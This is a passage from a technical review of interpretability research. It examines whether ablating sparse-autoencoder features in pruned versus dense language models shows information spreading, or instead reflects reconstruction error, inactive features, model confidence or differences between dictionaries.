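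Some heads start supporting the answer only after the ablation, while other components that had been opposing it stop doing so. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers' removal in the GPT-2 task to two heads that normally oppose the right name. Other heads had no large negative effect before the removal and began to contribute only afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the right token's logit without passing through other components. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect:

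$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

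Part of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before the model calculates the logits. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components' contributions to the logits are scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so it falls by less than half of the head's contribution even though no later component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but advise treating the figure as a rough guide.

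This matters for SAE features because researchers usually remove one by setting it to zero. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zero ablation strengthened the scaling every time, while replacing the head's output with its output on other text did so 91% of the time. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation factor fixed. Either precaution would be easy to add to a comparison of dense and pruned models.

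Their formula is harder to transfer because it measures only the repair of direct effects, and a feature in the middle of a model may work mostly through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large effects on the output even though those layers had almost no direct effect. To measure repair in such a feature, one would have to hold particular later components fixed and see how much larger the loss became.

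The newest work, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), questions whether "repair" is the right word. It studied how four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved this signal in steps, rather than deleting it, from its value on one statement to its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other weight-based directions. Of these contributions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. A component that responds only to a failure should instead do little until the signal drops below some level.

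On this account, ablation often stops later components from opposing the feature, rather than activating a backup. For example, a feature might add 3 logits to a token while a later component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the feature lowers the token's logit by 1, or by 3 if the later component is held fixed, as in the table's row for self-repair. But the token had only 1 logit of support before ablation, so the model never had a backup that could supply the missing 2. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests, though swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink the residual stream as deletion does. Their evidence comes from a single task and a selected group of components, so ablation may still activate backups elsewhere.

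If the opposition is fixed in the weights, pruning can change it. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of a response from how well the two components' weights aligned (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Deleting some of those weights could weaken the opposition, and removing a feature would then do more damage than before. This is only a guess, but it would be one concrete version of the "different compensatory strategy" that Borobia and colleagues proposed for Llama. McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether individual features show a Hydra effect as layers do, but nobody appears to have measured this for SAE features in the same model before and after pruning.

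## Does the measured change come from the feature at all?

The features that Borobia and colleagues removed may have contributed little to the divergences they measured. If so, the fall in Gemma and the rise in Llama may have nothing to do with spreading, redundancy or self-repair. The size of the divergence also depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, whether the feature was active before ablation, and how confident the model is. Nobody appears to have rerun the ablations while controlling for these factors, so one can only infer their influence from the published numbers.

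### Which output was the "original"?

Borobia and colleagues describe ablation in form (a), where the later layers receive the SAE's copy of the activation minus one feature, $\hat a - f_i d_i$. They compare the resulting prediction with the model's "original" output, which could mean the output of the untouched model, whose later layers receive the true activation $a$, or the output of a run in which those layers receive the complete copy $\hat a$. The code is public, so reading the ablation routine should settle which baseline they used.

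The choice makes a large difference. If the baseline is the run with the complete copy, the divergence reflects only the feature. If it is the untouched model, the divergence also includes the damage done by the copy. Let $r$ be the logit changes caused by replacing $a$ with $\hat a$, and let $\delta_i$ be the further changes caused by removing feature $i$. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}_i \approx \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(r+\delta_i) = \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(r) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta_i) + \mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\delta_i).$$

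The first term does not depend on $i$, so on a given prompt it is the same for every feature. Suppose the copy alone produces 0.690 nats and removing a feature adds 0.005. The experiment then gives 0.695 for this feature and nearly the same value for each of the other 199. If pruning makes the copy less disruptive, all 200 values fall, regardless of how pruning affected the features.

Such a term would explain why the averages for robust and fragile features are so close. The differences between these averages also give a rough estimate of how much the individual effects varied. The standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 features is 0.14 times the standard deviation among features. The typical difference in the six comparisons is about 0.6% of the average, which implies a standard deviation of only about 4% of the average. The 200 features would then all have nearly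 the same effect, even though they supposedly do unrelated things.

Sarkar and Deka's results for dense Gemma 2 2B, at the same layer, suggest something quite different. A participation ratio depends only on the number of features $N$ and on $c$, the standard deviation of their effects divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1+c^2}.$$

Sarkar and Deka's ratio of about 280, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, gives a $c$ of about 7.6. Their standard deviation was therefore more than seven times the average effect, while the March study implies a standard deviation of a twenty-fifth of the average. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Sarkar and Deka used a different dictionary and estimated effects from gradients. But the difference in method seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, and a large shared term would easily explain it.

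### How much the copy disturbs the model

A shared term could explain the results only if replacing the activation with the SAE's copy adds roughly half a nat or more to the measured change. That seems quite possible, because the copies were poor. In the dense models, the SAEs had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) between 0.36 and 0.41. Google's published SAEs for the Gemma models do much better. Borobia and colleagues measured an FVU below 0.025 for them, even on models that Wanda had pruned to 50% weight sparsity. Gupte and colleagues report worse figures for Google's SAEs, but even these imply an FVU of only about 0.12 in the middle layers of dense Gemma 2 2B.

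Even when an SAE copies activations much more accurately, substituting its copies can make a model's predictions considerably worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, tested TopK SAEs on three small Pythia models. In the middle layers, with 64 features per token, the SAEs explained 92% to 98% of the variance, yet putting their copies into the models raised the prediction loss by 16% to 19%. Dense Llama 3.2 1B has a perplexity of 17.7, which corresponds to a loss of 2.9 nats per token, so a proportional rise would be about half a nat. The average KL divergence in that model was 0.497. Because loss and KL divergence measure different things and the models differ, this similarity shows only that the shared term could be large enough to produce that divergence.

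In the same log, training on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the rise in loss from 27–29% to 8–10% at 32 features per token. The shorter training of the March study's Llama SAEs could therefore have affected the divergence measured in that model.

Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B on sentences where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They found that removing the reconstruction error terms from the residual stream "severely disrupts the model". But they removed the errors at many layers, while Borobia and colleagues put a reconstructed copy into only one.

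Two studies of GPT-2 are more reassuring about the quality of SAE copies. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards other real activations and recorded where the model's response suddenly grew. Using an SAE copy as the target shifted that point only slightly, so the copies mostly behaved like real activations. Although earlier work had suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that the errors of ordinary SAEs disturb the output about as much as random errors with matching statistics. If so, a copy with small errors should do little damage, but the March study's copies had large errors.

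A newly trained SAE would probably not remove the shared term from the pruned model either. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same texts poorly as smaller ones do, and that a linear function of the activation predicts more than 90% of the error's norm. The size of the error therefore depends largely on the text. The paper did not compare dense and pruned models, but its results suggest that some of the 64 prompts would produce large errors whichever feature one removed.

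### Does the reconstruction error move with the divergence?

If the divergence mostly reflects the copy, it should fall when the copy improves and rise when the copy gets worse, and it did so in all three models.

| Model | FVU, dense to pruned | Change in FVU | Change in mean KL | Perplexity, dense to pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.367 to 0.350 | −5% | −61% | 64.2 to 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.409 to 0.402 | −2% | −25% | 410 to 489 |
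| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.356 to 0.373 | +5% | +14% | 17.7 to 20.9 |

The six model versions also rank in nearly the same order by FVU as by average divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Gao and colleagues found a much cleaner relation in GPT-2. When they changed only the size of the SAE and kept the number of active features fixed, the divergence caused by the SAE's copy followed a power law in the copy's squared error.

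Three pairs are weak evidence, though, because FVU and divergence would move in the same direction in all three models one time in eight even if they were unrelated. The FVU values are also averages over SAEs trained from several random starting points.

The sizes of the changes are a bigger problem for the explanation based on reconstruction error. FVU is a squared error, and for small changes KL divergence is roughly a squared logit change, so we would expect the two to change by similar percentages. In Gemma 3, FVU improved by 5% while KL divergence fell by 61%. Someone who thinks compression spreads information across features can reasonably argue that the reconstruction error improved far too little to explain that fall.

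That reply isn't strong, because FVU is a poor guide to damage when comparing different models. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that the effect of a disturbance on the output could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the disturbance's direction. The measurements in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* also show a plateau, where small errors hardly change the output, followed by a steadier rise. Near the end of the plateau, a slightly smaller error could have a much smaller effect.

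A third difficulty is that FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations, which can differ greatly between models. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, the activations of a 410-million-parameter model had about 18 times the variance of those of a 70-million-parameter model. With eight features per token, the larger model had the better FVU (0.04 against 0.19), but its squared error was almost four times as large. Its loss also rose more, although the two loss results overlap within their margins of error. If pruning changed the variance of the activations or the sensitivity of the later layers, the damage from the copy could also change far more than the FVU suggests.

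Gupte and colleagues provide better support for the spreading explanation. They measured the divergence caused by replacing the activation with its copy in Gemma 2 2B, before and after pruning. They divided this by the divergence caused by setting the whole activation to zero and subtracted the result from one, so a perfect copy scores 1. In the middle layers, the score was 0.9887 in the dense model and 0.9894 after Wanda had removed half the weights. If the copies in the March study were equally stable, the 25% fall in Gemma 2 would need another cause, which could be spreading.

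The score is not very sensitive, however. Setting the whole activation to zero is so destructive that almost any copy looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues criticize their own results for this reason, because their GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on a similar measure even though its copy made GPT-4's predictions much worse. Because the score is a ratio, it also stays the same if pruning reduces both divergences by the same proportion. For example, zeroing the activation might cause a divergence of 10 nats in the dense model, while using the copy causes 0.11 nats. If the pruned model responds less to everything and both divergences fall by a quarter, the score does not change. Gupte and colleagues also used Google's SAEs, which made much smaller errors than those in the March study.

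### Features that were already silent

If Borobia and colleagues used the complete copy as their baseline, the shared term disappears and the measured change does come from the features. But an average feature is almost never active. Each SAE keeps 64 features per token, so the average firing rate is $64/9{,}216 = 0.69\%$ in Gemma 3, 0.35% in Gemma 2 and 0.39% in Llama. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the divergence from this baseline would be exactly zero.

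Borobia and colleagues measured the prediction at the last token of each prompt. A Gemma 3 feature with the average firing rate would be active at that token on fewer than one of the 64 prompts (0.44 on average). There is a 64% chance that it would be silent on all of them, and the chance is close to 80% in the other two models. If removing a feature matters only at the last token, the few active cases have to supply the whole average. For dense Gemma 3, they would need an average divergence of

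$$\frac{0.695}{0.0069} \approx 100 \text{ nats}.$$

The figure is about 260 nats for Gemma 2 and 127 for Llama. Even a divergence of 100 nats would mean that removing one feature divides the probability of the expected tokens by more than 10^40, which is not credible.

Using the untouched model as the baseline would explain the numbers. Whenever the feature is inactive, the later layers receive the complete copy, and the divergence equals the damage done by the copy. In Gemma 3, each group of 100 features gives 6,400 combinations of feature and prompt. At the average firing rate, the feature would be active in only about 44 of them. The other 6,356 would give the same value for every feature on a given prompt, so the two groups would almost inevitably have nearly equal averages.

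Two explanations could still attribute the measured change to the features, but both require large effects. The 200 selected features may fire more often than average, but even one active on 10% of tokens would have to cause about 7 nats of divergence each time, enough to divide the probability of the expected tokens by about a thousand. Borobia and colleagues may also have removed each feature at every token of the prompt, so that its absence at an earlier token could affect the last prediction through the attention layers. An average Gemma 3 feature is active on 1.8 of the 256 tokens, so removing it would have to add about 0.4 nats of divergence at the end of the prompt for each of those tokens, or about 1 nat in Gemma 2. Some features could have that much effect, but an average one probably wouldn't, since most of the tokens where it is active would be dozens of tokens earlier.

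Neither defence explains why the two groups agree. The March study's main result was that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones, so the robust group should contain more rare features. These would be inactive more often, so removing them should do less damage on average. For the averages to agree, removing rare features would have to do enough extra damage when they are active to offset their lower firing rate, to within about 1% in all six comparisons. It seems likely that the averages mainly reflect the damage done by the copy.

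### What pruning did to the models

Gemma 3 shows by far the largest fall in divergence, and pruning also damaged it far more than the other two models, raising its loss by 2.5 nats per token compared with about 0.17 nats in each of the others. Sun and colleagues found that removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only 28%, so it is surprising that Gemma 3's perplexity rose thirteenfold with 30% removed. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity gave Gemma 3 a perplexity of 333, much better than Wanda's result and contrary to the text of Borobia and colleagues' paper. Gemma 3 1B may be unusually fragile, or something may have gone wrong when they applied Wanda to it.

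In a model this badly damaged, weakened paths would reduce the effects of both a poor copy and a missing feature, so the shared term could fall even if the copy were no better.

Gemma 2 gives the spreading explanation better support, because its divergence fell although pruning did it little further damage. But its perplexity was already 410 before pruning. Borobia and colleagues call this value anomalous and suggest that the short context of 256 tokens may be partly responsible. That can hardly be the main reason, since Llama had the same context length and a perplexity of 17.7. Gupte and colleagues report a perplexity of 212 for Gemma 2 2B after Wanda had removed half its weights. They may have used different text, but removing half a model's weights should not halve its perplexity. A fault in how Borobia and colleagues ran the dense model seems more likely. They may, for example, have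 left out the special marker that normally opens a text. If the same fault affected the ablations, the fall in Gemma 2's divergence is a difference between two models that were both working abnormally.

### The same logit change can give different divergences

Suppose that pruning leaves a feature's effect on the logits exactly as it was. The KL divergence can still change if pruning alters the model's confidence. If an ablation lowers one token's logit by $d$ and leaves the others alone, the approximation for small changes becomes

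$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,d^2,$$

where $p$ is that token's probability before the ablation. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and approaches zero at both ends. The exact values for a loss of 0.5 logits are as follows.

| Probability of the token before ablation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.031 |
| 5% | 0.005 |

A change in confidence can therefore raise or lower the divergence. If pruning lowers the token's probability from 95% to 50%, the same ablation causes more than four times as much divergence, but if pruning lowers it from 50% to 5%, the ablation causes only a sixth as much. A drop from 50% to about 12% would reproduce the 61% fall in Gemma 3, and a drop from 80% to 75% would raise the divergence by 15%, about as much as in Llama. Neither result requires a change in how the model distributes information across features.

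We can't tell from the perplexities how confident the models were. A perplexity of 822 could come from a model that gives many tokens a small probability, or from one that is often confident and wrong. In this one-token example, the divergence would be smaller in both cases than for a model that gives its most likely token 50%. The entropy of the predictions would distinguish the two cases, because it measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens, whether or not they are right.

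*ScopeSAE* (2026) defends a new kind of SAE whose copies produced a higher KL divergence from the original model than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. The copies also raised the probability of the correct next token, and the paper attributes the higher divergence to these sharper predictions rather than to damage. This explanation conveniently favours the new method, but improvements do raise KL divergence too. A copy that drops some of the noise in a damaged model's activation could improve the model's predictions and still produce a large divergence, so a smaller divergence does not by itself mean less harm.

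A real feature usually changes many logits at once, which leaves spreading as a possible explanation. Suppose a feature raises the logits of a thousand tokens with a combined probability of 5%. If pruning flattens the predictions and raises that combined probability to 50%, removing the feature will cause a larger divergence than before, even though no single token has become more than moderately likely. Flatter predictions in Gemma 3 could therefore have hidden part of the effect of spreading instead of producing a similar effect. The published averages don't separate these cases, because they combine the feature's effect on the logits with the token probabilities used to weight that effect.

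## Has the model changed, or the dictionary used to read it?

Borobia and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the dense and pruned models. Even if the measured change came entirely from the features, it might therefore reflect a difference between the two dictionaries rather than a change in how information is arranged inside the model. If the pruned model's SAE divided the same information more finely, removing one feature would remove less of it, even though the model stored that information as before.

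### How a dictionary can divide information

In feature splitting, one dictionary has a single feature where another has several narrower ones. Suppose a model has to name the first letter of a word, and the information "starts with S" adds 3 logits to the right answer. One SAE has a single feature for all S-words, so removing it lowers the right answer's logit by 3 on every S-word. Another SAE has one feature for capitalised S-words and one for the rest. If half of the S-words are capitalised, removing either feature lowers the logit by 3 on half of them and by 0 on the others, for an average of 1.5.

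In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific feature carries its information there. Gupte and colleagues illustrate this with ten words that begin with S. The general S feature is active on *sand*, *sun*, *sea*, *soap*, *star*, *slow* and *sharp*. It is inactive on *short* and *small*, where a second feature replaces it, and on *sound*, where a third does. Training encourages absorption because an SAE may use only a few features at once, and one feature that represents both a specific word and its first letter leaves room for another. In the example with 3 logits, removing the general feature would cause a drop of 3 logits on seven words and no drop on the other three, for an average of 2.1.

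In both cases, a single feature still carries the whole signal on any given word, so neither is spreading in the relevant sense. But the average effect of ablating one feature over many prompts still falls, and Borobia and colleagues reported only such averages. An SAE can also split a feature into parts that are active together, which reduces the effect of ablating one part on individual prompts too.

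Both dictionaries had the same size and the same average firing rate, so an SAE could divide one kind of information more finely only by dividing another more coarsely or by using idle features. This limit applies to the dictionary as a whole, but not to the 200 features that Borobia and colleagues picked from it.

### One pruned model, two dictionaries

Results that Gupte and colleagues published in 2025 show that changing the dictionary can roughly double the number of features used per first letter. They removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and read the pruned model with two SAEs, Google's (trained on the dense model) and a new one trained on the pruned model's own activations. At layer 12 of the residual stream, Google's SAE used an average of 1.154 features per letter (30 across the alphabet), and the new one used 2.385 (62 across the alphabet).

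In their 2026 study, Gupte and colleagues also measured the absorption fraction, the average share of a letter's information that other features carry in place of its main ones. They used Google's SAE at the same layer before and after pruning.

| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | SAE | Absorption fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Google's | 0.099 |
| Half the weights removed by Wanda | Google's | 0.099 (2026), 0.106 (2025) |
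| Half the weights removed by Wanda | Newly trained | 0.355 |

Pruning the model hardly changed the absorption fraction, while changing the SAE more than tripled it. Complete absorption, where another feature takes over entirely, fell from 0.102 to 0.001 with the new SAE, so the information seems to have been divided into smaller portions across features. A reader who compared only the first and last rows could easily conclude that pruning spreads information across features.

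The table does not include a dense model read with a newly trained SAE. The 2025 study closely followed the settings of Google's SAEs, but small differences in training could still account for the finer division. Borobia and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their SAEs with the same procedure. The finer division also did not appear at the output of the same layer's MLP, where the new SAE used slightly fewer features per letter than Google's.

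The choice of SAE also changed how much its copy disturbed the model. On the same pruned Gemma 2, the new SAE explained slightly more of the variance than Google's (88.3% against 86.7%), but putting its copy into the model caused almost twice the divergence (0.219 nats against 0.114). This difference of about 0.1 nats comes from the dictionary alone, and it is larger than the rise that Borobia and colleagues measured in Llama and about half the fall they measured in Gemma 2.

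### Features that match across models but not across seeds

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. To see how much the seed matters, Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds and compared them. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Borobia and colleagues had expected a low figure, because activations can be written as a sum of a few directions in many roughly equivalent ways. The small training sample (1.5 million tokens, which the SAEs went through many times) may also have contributed.

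Between dense and lightly pruned models, however, 50% to 80% of features matched in most cases. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% matched in Gemma 3 and 79% in Gemma 2. Magnitude pruning at the same level left only 21% matching in Gemma 2. The highest figure was 84%, for Gemma 3 after Wanda removed 20% of the weights. Borobia and colleagues point out that these rates are 18 to 29 times the rate between seeds, and take this to confirm that they measured real effects of pruning.

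At face value, though, it is strange that the features of two SAEs match far better when the SAEs are trained on different models than when they are trained on the same one. The likely reason is that the comparison across models used the same seed for both SAEs. This is an inference, because Borobia and colleagues write only that seed 0 was "the reference" for these comparisons. If it is right, the SAEs for the dense and pruned versions started from identical weights, and part of the match could come from that shared start.

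A little geometry shows how forgiving the threshold is. Suppose that a feature starts as the same unit vector $s$ in both SAEs, and that training adds $ru$ to it in one and $rv$ in the other, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors at right angles to $s$ and to each other. The two SAEs have then learned unrelated things, but the cosine similarity of the resulting directions is

$$\frac{(s+ru)\cdot(s+rv)}{\|s+ru\|\,\|s+rv\|} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

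This stays above 0.7 as long as $r$ is below about 0.65. So training could move a feature by almost two thirds of its original length, in a different direction in each SAE, and the two versions would still match. With different seeds, the two starting directions would be almost at right angles in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so the features would match only if the SAEs learned the same thing.

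The problem should be worst for rare features. In a TopK SAE, a feature's direction normally changes only in response to tokens on which the feature is active. With batches of 2,048 tokens, a feature that is active on 0.01% of tokens would not be active at all in about four out of five training steps, whereas an average Gemma 3 feature would be active on about 14 tokens per batch. Rare features could therefore stay closer to their starting points and match more often. Borobia and colleagues found this pattern. After Wanda had removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 85% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 35% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that rare features rely on specialised weights, which pruning is less likely to disrupt, but their main result might be partly an effect of how the SAEs were initialised.

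Unchanged initial weights can't fully explain the matches. Borobia and colleagues reset inactive features every 2,000 steps, which would have erased the starting points of some of the rarest. Heavy pruning also eliminated most matches. Only 1.2% of Gemma 3's features had one after magnitude pruning at 60% weight sparsity, and even among the rarest fifth the rate fell from 76% at 30% sparsity to 23% at 50%. Directions that had barely moved from their starting points should have matched at any level of pruning. A shared start probably also leads two SAEs with similar training data to the same solution among many possible ones. If so, the match rate does measure how far pruning changed the activations, but the rate between different seeds is the wrong baseline.

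Matching the dense model's SAE from one seed with the pruned model's SAE from another would test whether the agreement depends on the shared seed. Borobia and colleagues already have the necessary SAEs. If the match rate falls to a few per cent, most of the agreement depended on the shared seed. If it stays above 50%, the inference is wrong.

This also affects the ablation experiment, in which the "robust" features were the 100 best-matched ones. If some of them matched because training had hardly changed them, there was little reason to expect them to be especially important to the model. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that another seed might have produced different robust and fragile features.

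### The same token, removed through different SAEs

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the effect of removing a feature depends on the SAE. The study used features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as *triangle* and *triangular*, because it is clear what such a feature represents and which token to watch. It used form (b) of ablation, which leaves the reconstruction error in place, so a poor reconstruction could not produce the result. It also measured the effect only at tokens where the feature was active, which ruled out inactive features as an explanation.

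Each of their 208 main tests covered one layer of one model, read with one family of SAEs. In 178 of them, removing these features lowered the corresponding token's logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. Single features therefore matter, but their effects were often tiny. At layer 12 of dense Gemma 2 2B, the logit fell by 0.012 on average. If no other logit changed, that would produce a KL divergence of at most 0.00002 nats, whereas Borobia and colleagues measured about 0.9 nats in the same model at the same layer. Other logits may well have changed more, and the two studies used different SAEs, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the 0.9 nats came mostly from the SAE's copy.

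Cho and colleagues then looked for redundancy using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation partway through the model to rank every token by how strongly the activation already supports it. They counted a token as recovered if its rank after ablation was no worse than about twice its rank before. Because they read the rank at the layer where they ablated the feature, self-repair by later layers can't explain a recovery, so the rest of the activation must still support the token.

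| Model | SAE family | Features whose token recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope (Google) | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 96% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that features are locally redundant under LlamaScope but not under the other two SAE families, and they attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. Their abstract describes it as a difference "on the same base model". But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models, not Gemma, so the model, tokenizer, dictionary size and training data all changed along with the SAE family.

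Recovery of rank is also a doubtful sign of redundancy, because rank depends on how close the other tokens' logits are. In Llama 3.1 8B, where almost every token recovered, the median feature lowered its token's final logit by 0.37. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, where far fewer recovered, the median reduction was 0.0024. A token with a clear lead keeps its rank after a drop of 0.37, but a very small drop can move a token down hundreds of places in the middle of the ranking, where many tokens have similar logits.

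The Gemma 3 rows are more useful because the model stays the same while the SAE family changes. With one family, 91% of tokens recovered, and with the other, 68%. This suggests that apparent redundancy depends on the SAE, although the two families did not provide features for the same set of tokens. When Cho and colleagues paired features for the same token at the same layer, across Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the recovery rates were almost equal (66% and 68%), but the sizes of the effects still differed. For the token *al*, as in "et al.", at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. The BatchTopK dictionary was twice as large, so a finer division of information can't explain this difference.

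The best evidence that an SAE can make information look more spread out comes from a smaller experiment. Cho and colleagues used four TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. All four had 18,432 features, but they differed in how many they kept on each token.

| Features kept per token | Average fall in the token's logit |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.152 |
| 50 | 0.094 |
| 75 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.036 |

With the language model unchanged, keeping four times as many features cut the effect of each to about a quarter, as one would expect if the SAE had divided the same information among more of them. The trend was weak among individual features (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a minority of them may have produced most of it. SAEs with a different activation function, JumpReLU, showed no trend.

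Borobia and colleagues never varied the number of features kept, so they avoided the simple form of this effect, but a subtler form is possible. Their SAEs reconstructed Gemma's activations a little more accurately after pruning and Llama's a little less accurately. If 64 features were more than enough for the pruned Gemma models but barely enough for the pruned Llama, each feature's effect should fall in Gemma and rise in Llama, as it did. This explanation is speculative, and the changes in reconstruction were probably too small to explain the 61% fall in Gemma 3.

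### Keeping the dictionary fixed

Using the same SAE to read both models avoids the problem of separately trained dictionaries, but the SAE may fit the pruned model less well. Gupte and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much worse the fit would be.

They start from a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Pruning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, so the output shifts by $\Delta W x$. The average squared size of this shift is the perturbation energy:

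$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how large the inputs are and how they vary together. In the earlier example with four inputs, magnitude pruning removed a weight of 0.3 on an input of size 10 and a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 2. If the inputs are uncorrelated, removing them gives a perturbation energy of $0.3^2 \times 10^2 + 0.2^2 \times 2^2 = 9.16$. Wanda also removed the 0.2 weight, but its other removed weight was 0.6 on an input of size 0.5, which gives $0.6^2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2^2 \times 2^2 = 0.25$.

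Wanda's scores account for the size of each input but not for correlations between inputs. If the two inputs whose weights it removed always rose and fell together, their contributions would add before squaring, and the energy would be $(0.3 + 0.4)^2 = 0.49$. SparseGPT, another one-shot pruning method, uses all of $\Sigma$ and can account for these correlations.

To connect the energy to the SAE, Gupte and colleagues assume that the SAE's output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. When pruning shifts an activation, the SAE's copy of it moves by at most $L$ times that distance, so the gap between the two grows by at most $1 + L$ times the shift. Google's SAEs don't strictly meet this assumption, because their JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero when it drops below a threshold, so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump.

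The energy predicted fairly well how the pruning methods would rank by damage to the SAEs. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B at 50% weight sparsity, the energy was 47.1 for magnitude pruning, 21.2 for Wanda and 20.7 for SparseGPT, and magnitude pruning did by far the most damage. The energy did not predict which layers would be damaged most, since the middle layers had the lowest energy but the greatest damage. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to changes that accumulate from earlier layers.

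### Two scores from groups of ten features

Gupte and colleagues used probes, small linear classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations, to calculate their scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

The score for spurious correlation removal is the share of the accuracy lost to the correlation that removing the features restores:

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

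Suppose a probe that predicts profession partly from gender is right 60% of the time on balanced data, and a probe trained without the bias is right 90% of the time. If removing ten gender features raises the first probe's accuracy to 69%, the score is $9/30 = 0.3$.

The score for targeted probe perturbation is the drop in accuracy of the targeted class's probe minus the average drop for the other classes' probes. In an example from Gupte and colleagues, removing features for book reviews lowers the book probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and that of two other probes by 5 and 1, so the score is 27 points.

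In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, pruning lowered both scores by a larger share than it did on average across all layers.

| Layers 9–17, 50% weight sparsity | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Wanda | 0.240 (−21%) | 0.030 (−28%) |
| Magnitude | 0.130 (−57%) | 0.009 (−79%) |

The results for single layers are less consistent. At layer 12, where Borobia and colleagues ran their ablations, Wanda lowered the first score from 0.292 to 0.218 but the second only from 0.025 to 0.024. Gupte and colleagues state that magnitude pruning was the most damaging method on every measure and at every layer, but this does not match their own figures. At layer 23, magnitude pruning raised the score for spurious correlations from 0.386 to 0.431, while Wanda left it unchanged.

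Gupte and colleagues treat a falling score as a sign that features have lost their causal influence on the model's behaviour. The probes can't show that, because they read the activations directly, regardless of how the later layers use them. A feature could strongly affect a probe's output but barely affect the next-token prediction, or the reverse.

Other measurements support their view that the old dictionary no longer fits. In the middle layers, Google's SAEs explained 87.6% of the variance in the dense model, 85.1% after Wanda pruning and 77.8% after magnitude pruning. More of the information therefore ended up in the reconstruction error, where removing features can't affect it.

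If compression had instead lowered the scores by spreading information across more features, removing more features should close the gap with the dense model. Gupte and colleagues repeated the test, removing between 2 and 500 features. The scores rose for every version of the model, but with ten or more features removed, the Wanda model's scores stayed below the dense model's by about the same percentage. This is evidence against simple spreading, but it isn't decisive, because removing hundreds of features also damages a good deal of unrelated information.

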